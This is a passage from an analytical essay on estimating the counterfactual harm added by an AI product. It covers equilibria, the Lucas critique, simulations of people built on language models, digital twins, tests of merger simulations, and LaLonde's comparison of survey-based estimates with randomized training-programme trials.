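The opposite problem arises when the model is right about each firm separately but wrong about how their choices are related. Suppose each of ten firms has a 30% chance of releasing a tool, but all follow the same industry leader, so either all release one or none do. The true q is 0.3 and the added harm is 59. A simulation that treats the firms as independent gives a 97% chance that at least one releases a tool, and an added harm of only 12. Checking the firms one at a time would not reveal this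 mistake. Multiplying by 0.98 for each firm is therefore safe only if each prediction is accurate given what the other firms have done.

### Feedback

When firms copy one another, a small error can become a large one. Suppose that each time some firms adopt a practice, 80% as many others copy them on average. If two more firms adopt it, another 1.6 follow on average, then 1.28, and so on. The total is 2 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10, five times the original shift. A model that leaves out the first two firms will therefore undercount adoption by ten. A model that includes them but stops after the first five terms will count fewer than seven of the ten.

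An error in the strength of copying can be worse. At a strength of 0.7 the multiplier is 3.3, and at 0.9 it is 10. At 1 or above the sum has no limit, and the change continues until there is nobody left to copy it. Modellers should therefore measure the strength most carefully when it is close to 1, where a small mistake has the largest effect.

Simulators that use each predicted state as the input for the next prediction have a similar problem, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls compounding error. Suppose one step can multiply an existing gap between the simulated and real states by at most L. If L is 0.8, the accumulated error never exceeds five times the error of a single step. If L is 1.2, it can reach 26 times that error after ten steps and 187 times after twenty.

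Reactions can also reduce an error. If a firm's release makes the market less attractive to others, some will hold back. With a response of −0.8 instead of 0.8, the multiplier is 1 / 1.8, or about 0.56. An analyst who wrongly predicts that one firm would have stayed out may have little to correct, because another firm would have taken its place.

### When errors cancel

An error that is the same size in both worlds cancels out when the analyst subtracts one incident count from the other. Suppose q is 0.5, so the correct counts are 120 and 75 incidents, and the model overstates both by 15 because its estimate of how often users report problems is wrong. It will predict 135 and 90, and the difference is still 45.

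This works only if the errors are equal in absolute size. If the model overstates both numbers by 20%, it will predict 144 and 90, a difference of 54, which is over the limit. The ratio between the two worlds would still be correct, so this error would not affect a limit on the percentage increase in incidents.

An analyst can also lose the benefit of cancellation by replacing one simulated figure with real data. If the analyst uses the 120 incidents in the company's records instead of the simulated 135, but keeps the simulated 90, the difference falls from 45 to 30 because only one of the two figures now contains the error. If the errors in the two worlds are about equally large and average out to zero, simulating both is more accurate only when the correlation between the errors is above one half. Otherwise the analyst should use the record.

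Mistakes about q do not cancel, because q describes what the rival would have done and affects only the baseline. More generally, a simulator that is accurate for the world with the AI may be less accurate for the world without it. Laudy calls this additional error an extrapolation penalty. He expects it to be small when the two conditions are similar, such as two doses of the same drug, but thinks it could be large when one condition is new to the simulator or works through a different mechanism. By this reasoning, simulating a chatbot without a minor feature should add less error than simulating a society without a chatbot it has used for years.

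Some simulators also misestimate the difference itself. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models simulating human participants tend to overestimate effects, and sometimes produce significant effects where people showed none.

### Several stable outcomes

The bounds above assume that the analyst can limit how wrong the predictions are. This may be impossible even with perfect knowledge of what each firm wants. Suppose that without the company's tool, the market would have room for one replacement, and two rivals, A and B, are considering releasing one. A firm that releases a tool alone earns $3 million. If both release one, each loses $1 million. A firm that stays out earns nothing.

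Economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm could do better by changing only its own. There are three here: A releases and B stays out, B releases and A stays out, or each releases with probability 3/4, which makes both firms indifferent between releasing and staying out. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) uses a two-firm example with the same three kinds of equilibrium.

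If A's tool would lead to 50 incidents and B's to 110, the company's tool added 70 incidents in the first equilibrium and 10 in the second. Both outcomes fit the same profits, so more precise profit data would not help. The analyst also needs to know how the market settles on one equilibrium. *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* (2020) treats this selection rule as a separate part of the prediction. Researchers see only one outcome of the existing game, and a new policy creates a different game that may have a different selection rule.

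Sometimes the choice of equilibrium makes little difference. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (2026) simulates market-entry subsidies in 10,000 cases that had several equilibria before the subsidy. The stable equilibria usually come in mirror-image pairs, with the two firms' roles swapped. In at least 90% of the cases where several stable equilibria remained after the subsidy, they gave the same prediction of how often two firms would serve the market. Predictions of which firm would serve it varied enormously. The selection rule therefore matters to a harm judgement to the extent that the firms' products differ in safety. If A's and B's tools would each have led to 80 incidents, the added harm would be 40 in both equilibria with a single release.

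Li and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that airlines decide in a fixed order, which leaves only one equilibrium. They also test the route between Philadelphia and San Francisco without that assumption. In 27 of 5,000 simulations, either American or Delta could have started nonstop flights, but not both. The merged airline's predicted fare typically differed by only about $3 between these outcomes, so the assumption had little effect on the predicted fare for that route.

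When the outcomes differ, an analyst can report all of them. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* allows any mixture of equilibria and gives a set of predictions instead of one. *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (2019) also allows for actors who make small mistakes or whose goals differ slightly from those in the model, and then searches for the most optimistic and most pessimistic results. In the example with A and B, suppose a firm might pass up a gain of up to $1 million. Then both firms might release their tools and lose $1 million each, because withdrawing would save each firm only that much. If a race between them led to 130 incidents, the company's tool would have prevented 10. The possible effects would range from 10 incidents prevented to at least 70 added. That range is too wide for a verdict, but reporting it is more honest than giving a single number that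 depends on an unstated selection rule.

### Behaviour that changes with the policy

Models usually predict what firms and people will do from their past behaviour. The economist Robert Lucas objected in 1976 that patterns in past behaviour may not hold when policy changes, because people adapt their decision rules to the policy they expect. In the standard example, unemployment had historically been lower when inflation was higher, but governments could not rely on this relation to create jobs by accepting more inflation.

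Suppose the rival in the original example released a similar tool after four of the company's last eight launches. A modeller might conclude that q is 0.5. But in all eight cases the company had already released something. Without the company's launch, the rival would have been less likely to release a tool if it was trying to keep up, and more likely if the company's launches had deterred it. The modeller cannot tell from the record which explanation is right, and the two put q on opposite sides of 0.43.

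A limit on added harm could change how companies behave. If regulators excuse harm that a rival would have caused anyway, a company benefits from having rivals that seem ready to release. It might license its technology to one of them, or withhold evidence that a competitor's project has failed. An estimate of q made before the rule existed would then be out of date.

Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, measures the problem in simulated economies. DSGE models, which central banks use, describe households and firms that plan ahead and take policy into account. Xu treats several of these models as if they were real economies, trains neural networks on data generated under one policy, and tests the networks' one-step-ahead predictions after the policy changes. Xu measures the errors relative to the economy's usual fluctuations.

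Under the old policy, the networks' errors were between about 0.004 and 0.08. They rose to between 1.2 and 2.9 in an economy where government spending became higher and more persistent, and were between 3.3 and 18.9 after changes to unemployment benefits, a carbon tax or the cost of starting a firm. But the errors were only 0.16 to 0.28 in three other economies, where the new policies, such as a stronger response to inflation by the central bank, kept the economy within a narrower part of the range the networks were trained on. Lucas's objection therefore matters most when a policy moves the economy outside that range.

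When Xu trained the networks on simulated data that covered other policies as well, errors were 10 to 280 times smaller where the new policy had shifted the economy. But the economic model that produced the extra data also served as the "real" economy in the test, and the tested policies were within the range that the data covered. An analyst estimating what would have happened without a major AI system has no exact model of that world, and an approximate one may not be enough. When Xu tested the response to very large shocks, a simplified version of the true economic model did worse than one of the neural networks trained only on ordinary data.

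Some economists think they can answer Lucas's critique without a complete model of behaviour. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, show that in a broad family of models, researchers can predict the effects of a new policy rule from measured responses to surprises under the old one. The surprises must include both immediate changes and news about future ones. Roughly, if people respond only to the present and expected path of policy, researchers can combine these surprises to imitate the path that a new rule would produce. The result applies to models in which responses are proportional to the size of the change, an assumption that is doubtful for a decision such as whether to release a product.

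Another answer is that people may be slow to notice small changes. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) draws on earlier work to argue that forecasts based on past behaviour can therefore still be useful when a policy departs only slightly and briefly from what people expect. This would support a forecast of what happens if a company delays a minor update by a week, but not a claim about what society would be like if a widely used AI system had never existed.

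### What past behaviour leaves open

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that, without further assumptions, a modeller can predict little about what an actor would do in a new situation by inferring what it believes and wants. The paper is about predicting AI systems, but its mathematics applies to any actor that picks the best option according to its own causal model of the world.

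In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. It knows exactly how often each works in its current patients, and observers have the same data. Hospitals now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug that brings their blood pressure to a healthy level. In the existing data, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure without the second drug. Half of them do well on treatment 0, and all of them do well on treatment 1. Nobody has seen how the treatments work in the other 60% once the second drug has corrected their blood pressure. The AI could hold either of two beliefs about how these patients would respond, both compatible with everything it has observed.

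| Patients who do well | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure healthy anyway (40% of patients) | half | all |
| Corrected by the second drug (60%), first belief | none | two thirds |
| Corrected by the second drug (60%), second belief | all | none |
| All patients, first belief | 20% | 80% |
| All patients, second belief | 80% | 40% |

The AI will choose treatment 1 if it holds the first belief and treatment 0 if it holds the second. Its past choices do not show which belief it holds, because both beliefs lead to the same choices for its current patients.

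Bellot and colleagues also show that observers can rule out a choice only when another option's worst possible result is better than that choice's best possible result. In the example, treatment 1 would help between 40% and 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 between 20% and 80%. These ranges overlap, so observers cannot rule out either treatment. If 80% of patients had had healthy blood pressure instead of 40%, the ranges would have been 80% to 100% for treatment 1 and 40% to 60% for treatment 0, and observers could have ruled out treatment 0. Past behaviour is therefore more informative about a situation the more often the actor has already been in it. If observers know that something in the actor's environment has changed but not how, they cannot rule out any choice, however much data they have.

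These results assume that the actor understands the effects of its current choices, always picks the best option, and pursues a goal that observers can measure. Bellot and colleagues show that relaxing these assumptions widens the ranges further. The assumptions probably fit a firm less well than a medical AI, since outsiders seldom know how a firm weighs profit against reputation or legal risk.

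The rival in the original example has never had to decide whether to release a tool in a market where the company had released nothing. Based on its past choices alone, q could be anything from 0 to 1, and the added harm anything from 10 to 80. Li and colleagues get much narrower results from airlines' past choices because they add a detailed model of costs, demand and profits. Their conclusions depend on how accurate that model is, but without some assumptions about what firms want, an analyst will rarely reach a verdict.

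More varied observations can also narrow the range. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing an actor in several environments gives tighter limits than observing it in one. If the company never offered its tool in some countries where the rival operates, the rival's decisions there would narrow the range for q more than further launches in the company's home market would, provided the rival faces similar customers and laws in both places.

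## How well models of people and firms predict real responses

Whether an actor model is good enough for a harm judgement depends on how large its errors are. Researchers can measure those errors when someone has taken the action whose effects the model predicts. For people, they compare the responses of simulated and real participants in an experiment. For firms, they usually forecast a merger's effect on prices from pre-merger data and then compare the forecast with the actual change.

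### Realistic answers and inaccurate effects

Researchers often defend the use of simulated people by showing that the simulated answers resemble real ones. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether simulations that give realistic answers also estimate treatment effects accurately. They used an experiment on climate attitudes with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The experimenters had randomly assigned each person to a control group or to one of 11 interventions, such as reading about the scientific consensus or writing a letter to future generations, and then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and effort on a task that could get up to eight trees planted.

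Li and Ji gave three language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) a profile of each participant, including age, country, education, possessions and political views, plus the text of any intervention the person had received. Each model predicted the person's answers. An intervention's simulated effect was the difference between the average predictions with and without it. Li and Ji also fitted two kinds of regression to the same profiles. All outcomes are on a scale from 0 to 100.

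| | Average error in one person's answer | Average error in an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The language models' errors were only 7% larger than the regressions' when predicting answers, but more than twice as large when predicting effects. This can happen because an effect is a small difference between two averages. Suppose average belief is 70 without an intervention and 73 with it. A model that predicts 69 and 76 is close both times, but its predicted effect is 7 instead of 3. The errors would have cancelled out if both predictions had been off by the same amount in the same direction.

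The regressions had an advantage, however, because Li and Ji fitted a separate one for each intervention, using the real answers of people who had received it. Nobody could do that for an untried intervention, which is when a simulation would be most useful. The measured effects are also noisy. With 62 countries and 12 groups, each effect within a country compares about 80 people with about 80 others, so chance accounts for some of the error in both rows.

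The results on choosing prompts are more worrying, and they don't depend on the regressions. Li and Ji tried out several prompts on people from the control group, as a developer would have to do before knowing an intervention's effect. A prompt that included the real answers of six similar people produced the most realistic answers. In the full test, this prompt gave the smallest errors in predicting people's answers for all three models, but it increased the error in the estimated effect in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the estimated effect on tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. These errors grew even though the prompt contained real responses to the same intervention from people in the same country.

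Another prompt had the models reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their behaviour. It reduced the error in the predicted effect in eight of the nine combinations, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall. But the models' answers were not consistently more realistic, so a developer who judged prompts by realism would have had no reason to choose it.

The largest errors were in predicting behaviour rather than opinions. The correlation between belief in climate change and tree planting was only 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers and 0.75 with the reasoning prompt. Li and Ji also rewrote three of the interventions to argue the opposite case. GPT-4o-mini's predicted effects on opinions generally moved in the expected direction, but its predicted effects on tree planting followed no consistent pattern. This is a serious weakness for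 harm judgements, which usually depend on behaviour, such as whether somebody would have gone to a doctor.

Li and Ji found a similarly weak link between realism and accuracy in two other experiments, which had a total of 20,785 participants. But all three experiments were about climate change, and the three models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The study therefore shows that realism is poor evidence that predicted effects are accurate, but it doesn't establish how accurate a better model could be.

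### Results with larger and newer models

Larger models have done better. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate participants in 70 US survey experiments. Across 476 effects, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization alone does not explain it.

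Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still be the wrong size. If the real effects are 1, 2 and 4 points and the predictions are 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is perfect, although every prediction is twice the real effect. Li and Ji note that earlier simulations tended to get the direction and ranking of effects right but exaggerate their size. Such a model could help a company pick the better of two warning labels, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether a product exceeds a limit on added harm.

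Real data can help correct the size of a simulated effect. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2026) calibrated simulated choices on 10% of the regions in a field experiment and estimated an effect of −65 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) outside the calibration data, close to the −60 that the full experiment found. But this method requires someone to have run at least part of the experiment. If everyone already uses an AI system, there may be no region without it to calibrate on.

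The most recent models forecast effects fairly accurately when researchers ask for the effect directly instead of simulating participants. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models without internet access the published plans of economics studies, nearly all randomized trials, and asked the models to predict each effect. Vivalt scored only papers that first appeared after the models' training data ended, which left 1,459 effects from 36 papers for the older models and 862 effects from 21 papers for the newest, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

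Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale where people's answers have a standard deviation of 30, that would be 1.6 points. Some errors were much larger, so the mean was 0.098. The next table compares Astra with other forecasts of the same 862 effects by mean squared error, which gives large errors extra weight.

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.040 |
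| Predict the average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Part of Astra's remaining error comes from the experiments. A trial's result differs from the true effect by chance, so even a perfect forecast would miss it slightly. If the forecast is unrelated to that chance error, then on average:

(forecast − result)² = (forecast − true effect)² + (standard error of the trial)²

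Where the papers gave enough information, Vivalt subtracted the error due to noise in the trials. This reduced Astra's mean squared error on those papers from 0.024 to 0.015, so noise accounted for nearly 40% of the apparent error.

The models also gave useful estimates of their own uncertainty. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained between 75% and 83% of results, and those from GPT-5.1 contained 65%. Errors were generally larger when the range was wider. An analyst enforcing a limit could therefore check whether the whole range is above or below it.

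These results are much more encouraging than Li and Ji's, but Vivalt used a different method on different experiments, so we can't tell how much of the improvement is due to newer models. The task was also easier in one respect, because each study had a written plan that defined the treatment, the participants and the outcome, and models tended to do better with longer plans. An AI product release has no such plan, and the alternative to it may be vague. A forecast of an average effect also doesn't show who would have been better off without the treatment.

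### Predicting particular people

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that has detailed information about one real person and is meant to answer as that person would. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and preferences. They then ran 19 studies, with 164 outcomes, on both the people and their twins.

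The twins scored 75% for accuracy, meaning their answers were off by a quarter of the scale on average. Random answers scored 63%, and people who answered the same questions twice scored 82% against their own earlier answers, though that figure comes from different tasks. Twins given only 14 demographic facts were about as accurate as those given all 500 answers. With the full set of answers, the twins better reflected differences between people, but the average correlation between people and their twins was still only 0.20.

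The twins' average answers differed from the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as accurate as asking ten people. The twins' answers also varied too little from person to person, and they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. These errors could hide harm to people outside those groups.

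In a later version of the paper, Peng and colleagues add that twins are too rational. This could bias a harm judgement in either direction. The simulation will underestimate the harm if simulated users are too sensible to follow a chatbot's bad advice. It will overestimate the harm if they are too sensible in the world without the chatbot, where real people might also have ignored a worrying symptom.

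*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examined whether twins respond to an intervention as their human counterparts do. It used 12 comparisons from well-known psychology experiments, each with two conditions, with twins running on GPT-4.1-mini. Here are five of the 12, with effects in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Effect on people | Effect on twins | Correlation between person and twin |
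|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (the same choice in different words) | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| Prices for buying and selling the same thing | 1.68 | 1.35 | 0.072 |
| Anchoring (an irrelevant number before an estimate) | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 |
| Proportion dominance (a share against a number) | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 |
| Sunk cost (money already spent) | −0.62 | 0.91 | 0.000 |

Wang and colleagues subtracted the average answer in each condition before calculating the correlations. The correlations therefore measure how well the twins predicted who would answer unusually high or low compared with others in the same condition. The median was 0.028, which means that a typical set of twins explained less than 0.1% of the variation between people.

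Twins can reproduce an average effect without any information about individuals. If we shuffled the twins' answers among the people in each condition, the averages and the difference between them would stay the same, but any link between a person's answers and their own twin's would disappear. In the framing experiment, that link was almost absent even without shuffling.

Twins reproduced average effects only some of the time in the data of Wang and colleagues, who stress that twins can do this. The twins' effect had the right direction in seven of the 12 comparisons, the wrong direction in four, and was absent in one. It was within a quarter of the human effect in only two comparisons, framing and prices.

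An accurate twin would be very useful to someone investigating harm to one person, because it could predict what that person would have done without the AI. These twins could provide little more than the average answer for everybody, which would sometimes be wrong.

The twins also do little to make an experiment more precise. Researchers can combine the twins' predictions with real answers using a method that corrects the twins' average error. If the predictions and real answers have a correlation of ρ, this reduces the variance of the estimate by at most about ρ². In the best of the 12 comparisons, ρ was 0.26, so the reduction is at most about 6.7%, equivalent to recruiting about 7% more people. This would not be enough to make up for the shortfall in a study that recruited only 90% of the participants it needed.

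Newer models were only partly better. In a second test, Wang and colleagues used a survey of how much Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility. The real overestimates ranged from 24 to 38 points. GPT-4.1-mini missed them by 45 points on average and GPT-5.4 by 23, while the correlation with individual answers rose only from 0.19 to 0.22. Qwen3.8-27B, the most accurate of the six models on the overestimates, still missed by 16 points. These figures describe differences between groups of people, so they don't show how well the newer models would predict responses to an intervention.

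### Simulated mergers and real prices

Economists have tested models of firms mainly on mergers. In a merger simulation, they use data from before the merger to estimate how customers respond to prices. They then work out the firms' costs, usually by assuming that each firm sets the prices that earn it the most profit, given its rivals' prices. Finally, they calculate what prices would be if the merging firms had one owner.

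Suppose two airlines fly the same route, and each earns $50 per passenger after the cost of carrying them. When the first airline raises its fare, 20% of the passengers it loses switch to the second. If the airlines merge, the merged company still earns $50 from each passenger who switches, which averages 0.2 × $50 = $10 for every passenger the first airline loses. The merger therefore gives the first airline the same incentive to raise its fare as a $10 increase in its cost per passenger would.

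A full simulation works out how much fares would rise as a result, including how other airlines would adjust theirs. But the merger might reduce costs, and a saving of $10 per passenger would cancel the first airline's incentive to raise fares. Or the remaining airlines might compete less fiercely, and fares would then rise more than the simulation predicts.

The largest test is *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, 2026), which covers 101 mergers between makers of packaged consumer goods. The simulations typically predicted larger price changes than actually occurred. But they were better at identifying the mergers with large price changes than two simpler methods: presuming harm when a merger makes a market too concentrated, and approximating the merger's effect without a full simulation. Like GPT-4's predictions of survey experiments, merger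 simulations seem more reliable for ranking effects than for predicting their size.

All 101 mergers went ahead, which may explain some of the overprediction. *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman) reports that US authorities challenge mergers that they expect to raise prices by more than about 4% to 8%. A merger with a high simulated price rise is therefore more likely to go ahead if the authorities have other reasons to expect a small one, such as a new competitor about to enter the market. Simulations would then predict price rises that are too large for the mergers that happened, even if they were accurate for the ones that didn't.

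Simulations of airline mergers have erred in the other direction. Peters (2006), in *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, used data from before five mergers in the 1980s to predict fares, and found that the standard methods did not generally forecast them accurately. Werden, Froeb and Scheffman (2004), in *A Daubert Discipline for Merger Simulation*, describe an earlier version of this work as showing that the forecasts were too low. An analyst can't correct the bias by scaling down every simulated effect, because the right correction for packaged goods would have made the airline forecasts worse.

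To find out what the forecasts had missed, Peters added post-merger information to the model. Most of the unexplained change in fares came from the supply side, meaning the airlines' costs and how they set fares, rather than from the change in ownership. Peters concluded that an important part of the error arose because airlines did not behave as assumed in the model. This kind of error is hard to detect beforehand, because a model that fits pre-merger fares well can still be wrong about how the airlines will compete after the merger.

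*Bridging Quasi-Experimental and Structural Approaches for Robust Evaluation of US Airline Mergers* (Aryal, Chattopadhyaya and Ciliberto, 2025) separates the effect of changed costs from that of changed competition in four more recent airline mergers. It finds no gains in efficiency and no systematic change in how the airlines competed. In one merger, tougher competition partly offset rising costs. So Peters's explanation may not apply to other mergers, and modellers can't assume that firms will compete less after every merger.

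Werden and colleagues suggest that an expert who presents a merger simulation in court should either justify each modelling choice that could matter or show how the result changes without it. The same rule would be sensible for claims about AI. If a company's simulation assumes that its rivals act independently, the company should show what happens if they follow one another, since changing that assumption can reverse the conclusion.

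### The measured effect of a merger is also an estimate

In all these tests, the researchers compare a forecast with the merger's "realized" effect. But they can observe only the prices after the merger, so they have to estimate what prices would have been without it.

The usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose fares rise by 12% on routes that both merging airlines used to fly, and by 5% on comparison routes. If fares on the first group would also have risen by 5% without the merger, the merger raised them by 7 percentage points. But if the merger itself caused 2 points of the rise on the comparison routes, the correct figure is 9 points.

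Orchinik and Remer (2023), in *What's the Difference?*, find evidence of this problem in four US airline mergers. Fares also rose on routes that only one of the merging airlines had flown, which were about ten times as common as routes both had flown. The researchers attribute these fare increases to the merged airline meeting its remaining rivals on more routes, which gave all of them more reason to avoid a price war. A researcher who uses routes flown by only one of the merging airlines as a comparison will underestimate the merger's effect on fares.

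They also estimated each merger's effect in several ways. For the merger of Southwest and AirTran, difference-in-differences gave a fare increase of 8% to 9%. Matching each affected route with the most similar unaffected ones gave a decrease of 9% to 19% in the first year. A simulation that predicted a 5% increase would be 3 to 4 percentage points too low by the first method and 14 to 24 points too high by the second.

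Earlier research has the same problem. Orchinik and Remer describe two studies that used different comparison routes to measure the effects of the same two 1986 mergers. One found that fares did not change after TWA merged with Ozark and rose by almost 10% after Northwest merged with Republic. The other found that fares rose after the TWA merger and fell after the Northwest merger. Peters studied five mergers from the same period, so part of his apparent forecast error may come from errors in measuring the mergers' effects.

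*Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* reports that mergers in packaged goods changed prices by an average of −0.6% to 1.6%, depending on the method. That range is narrower, but it still includes both price decreases and increases.

Vivalt's correction for noise would not solve this, because it removes the chance error in a trial, where random assignment makes the comparison group fair. Nobody assigns mergers at random, and a badly chosen set of comparison routes gives the wrong answer however many passengers the data cover. A test of a merger simulation can therefore show that two estimates of what would have happened without the merger agree, but not that either is correct. Their agreement is reassuring if they rest on different assumptions.

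### Predicting governments and regulators

Few comparable tests exist for models of governments and regulators. The studies of mergers come close, because Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman infer from past cases how large an expected price rise leads US authorities to object, and use this to estimate what would happen under stricter enforcement. But even if their model fits past cases, that would not show that it can predict decisions by new officials or about a new kind of product.

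Researchers have tested language models more on predicting the effects of policies than on predicting whether governments will adopt them. For example, Vivalt's sample includes studies of school phone bans and of limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits, and the models had to predict what these policies would do. Vivalt also cites evidence that AI now beats people at forecasting geopolitical events, which often depend on government decisions. But those forecasts are about what governments will actually do, and nobody can observe what a government would have done if a company had never released its product.

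The lack of evidence matters because a regulator's response can decide a harm judgement. In the earlier example, a company's tool led to 120 incidents, when there would have been 110 with only a rival's tool and 40 with neither. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the rival would have tried to release its tool. If no regulator would have stopped it, the company's tool added 80 − 70 × 0.8 = 24 incidents on average, which is within the limit of 50. If a regulator would have blocked half of such attempts, the chance of a release falls to 40% and the average rises to 80 − 70 × 0.4 = 52, which is over the limit. An analyst who has studied the rival carefully could therefore still reach the wrong verdict by misjudging the regulator.

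## Checking counterfactual estimates against randomized experiments

The control group in a randomized trial shows what would have happened, on average, to the treated group without the treatment. An analyst can hide the control group's results, estimate the missing outcome by some other method, and then compare the estimate with those results. If the two differ by more than chance allows, the method has failed in that case. This check is stricter than the one available for a merger forecast, which economists can compare only with another estimate of what prices would have been without the merger. The trial can check only estimates of averages, because no trial records both outcomes for the same person.

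### LaLonde's test

The best-known check of this kind is the economist Robert LaLonde's *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986). He used a trial of the National Supported Work Demonstration, a US programme of the mid-1970s that offered people with very poor job prospects counselling and a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months. The women in his data were long-term welfare recipients, and the men were former drug addicts, former offenders and high school dropouts. The organizers randomly assigned qualified applicants to the programme or to a control group that got no help from it.

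| Average yearly earnings, in 1982 dollars | Women, 1975 | Women, 1979 | Men, 1975 | Men, 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the programme | $895 | $4,670 | $3,066 | $5,976 |
| Control group | $877 | $3,819 | $3,027 | $5,090 |
| Difference | $18 | $851 | $39 | $886 |

The programme raised yearly earnings by $851 for women and $886 for men. Women in the programme earned $3,775 more in 1979 than in 1975, but the earnings of women in the control group also rose, by $2,942. Comparing only the women's earnings before and after the programme would have put its effect at more than four times the true size. One likely reason the control group's earnings rose is that people apply for such programmes when they are out of work, and many of them would have found a job anyway.

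LaLonde then set the control group aside and estimated the programme's effect as an economist without a trial would have. He took comparison groups from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS). The CPS data came with social security records of earnings. The men in these surveys were older, better educated and much richer than the trainees, so LaLonde also formed smaller groups of people who met some of the programme's entry conditions, such as being out of work. These are some of his estimates for men.

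| Comparison group | Difference in 1978 earnings | Difference in earnings growth, 1975–78 | Adjusted for all recorded characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial's control group | $886 | $847 | $662 |
| PSID, all male household heads | −$15,578 | $425 | −$1,228 |
| PSID, not working in spring 1976 | −$4,020 | $484 | −$792 |
| CPS, all men | −$8,870 | $1,714 | −$805 |
| CPS, unemployed in 1976 and poor in 1975 | −$1,300 | −$1,637 | $1,466 |

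The choice of method makes little difference with the control group, but with the survey groups the estimates range from a loss of over $15,000 to a gain of $1,714. Chance explains some of the spread, since the standard errors in the last column are between about $500 and $1,000. But no method was reliably close. Comparing growth in earnings, for example, came within $500 of the truth for both PSID groups but missed by about $2,500 for the poorest CPS group.

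To screen out bad estimates, economists can check whether a method finds a gap between the two groups in 1975, before the programme began. A method that adjusts properly for the differences between the groups should find none. LaLonde tried this check, and for women it could accept bad estimates and reject good ones.

One comparison group consisted of PSID women who received welfare in 1975. Adjusting for age, schooling and race gave an estimated effect of $870, only $19 from the true effect. But the same method found an earnings gap of about $1,500 between this group and the trainees in 1975, so a careful economist would have rejected the estimate. Another group consisted of welfare recipients who were also not working when interviewed in 1976. They had earned almost the same as the trainees in 1975, and every method gave an effect of about $3,000. A careful economist would have accepted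 that figure, which is roughly 3.5 times the true effect.

The second group failed as a comparison because its earnings reached only $1,602 by 1979, while the control women's reached $3,819. The control women had applied for a job programme, so they were probably keener to work or better able to. The survey women were also about seven years older on average, although adjusting for age hardly changed the result. An analyst could not have told from the 1975 figures that the two groups' earnings were about to diverge.

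### Choosing people who are more alike

Dehejia and Wahba (1999), in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*, argued that LaLonde's comparison groups contained too many people who were nothing like the trainees. They used the propensity score, which is the probability that somebody with given characteristics received the treatment. Their method had four steps:

1. Put the trainees and the survey respondents together, and estimate each person's score from age, education, ethnicity, marital status and past earnings. A score of 0.2 means that about 20 of every 100 such people in the combined data are trainees.
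2. Discard the respondents whose scores are lower than any trainee's. This removed 1,333 of 2,490 men from the PSID and 12,611 of 15,992 from the CPS.
3. Sort everybody left into bands of similar scores, or match each trainee with the respondent whose score is closest.
4. Compare earnings within each band or pair, and average the differences over the trainees.

Dehejia and Wahba applied it to the men in LaLonde's data whose 1974 earnings they could also establish. A larger share of these men had been unemployed before the programme than in LaLonde's full sample, and the trial's estimate for them was higher, at $1,794.

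| Method | PSID men | CPS men |
|---|---|---|
| Simple difference in earnings | −$15,205 | −$8,498 |
| Bands of similar scores | $1,608 | $1,713 |
| Closest match | $1,691 | $1,582 |

Part of this striking improvement must be luck. When Dehejia and Wahba also adjusted for differences within the bands, the standard errors were $1,581 for the PSID and $1,152 for the CPS. Estimates that imprecise would usually miss the benchmark by more than these did.

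The method also assumes that, without the programme, trainees and survey respondents with the same recorded characteristics would have earned the same on average. Economists call this assumption unconfoundedness, and it is more plausible when the records are more detailed. When Dehejia and Wahba left out a single variable, 1974 earnings, the estimates from score bands fell to between −$1,023 and $482 for the three PSID groups, while those for the CPS groups stayed between $1,234 and $1,588. They point out that an analyst without a trial could have taken this disagreement between surveys as a warning. Agreement would be less informative, because two surveys can both lack the same important variable.

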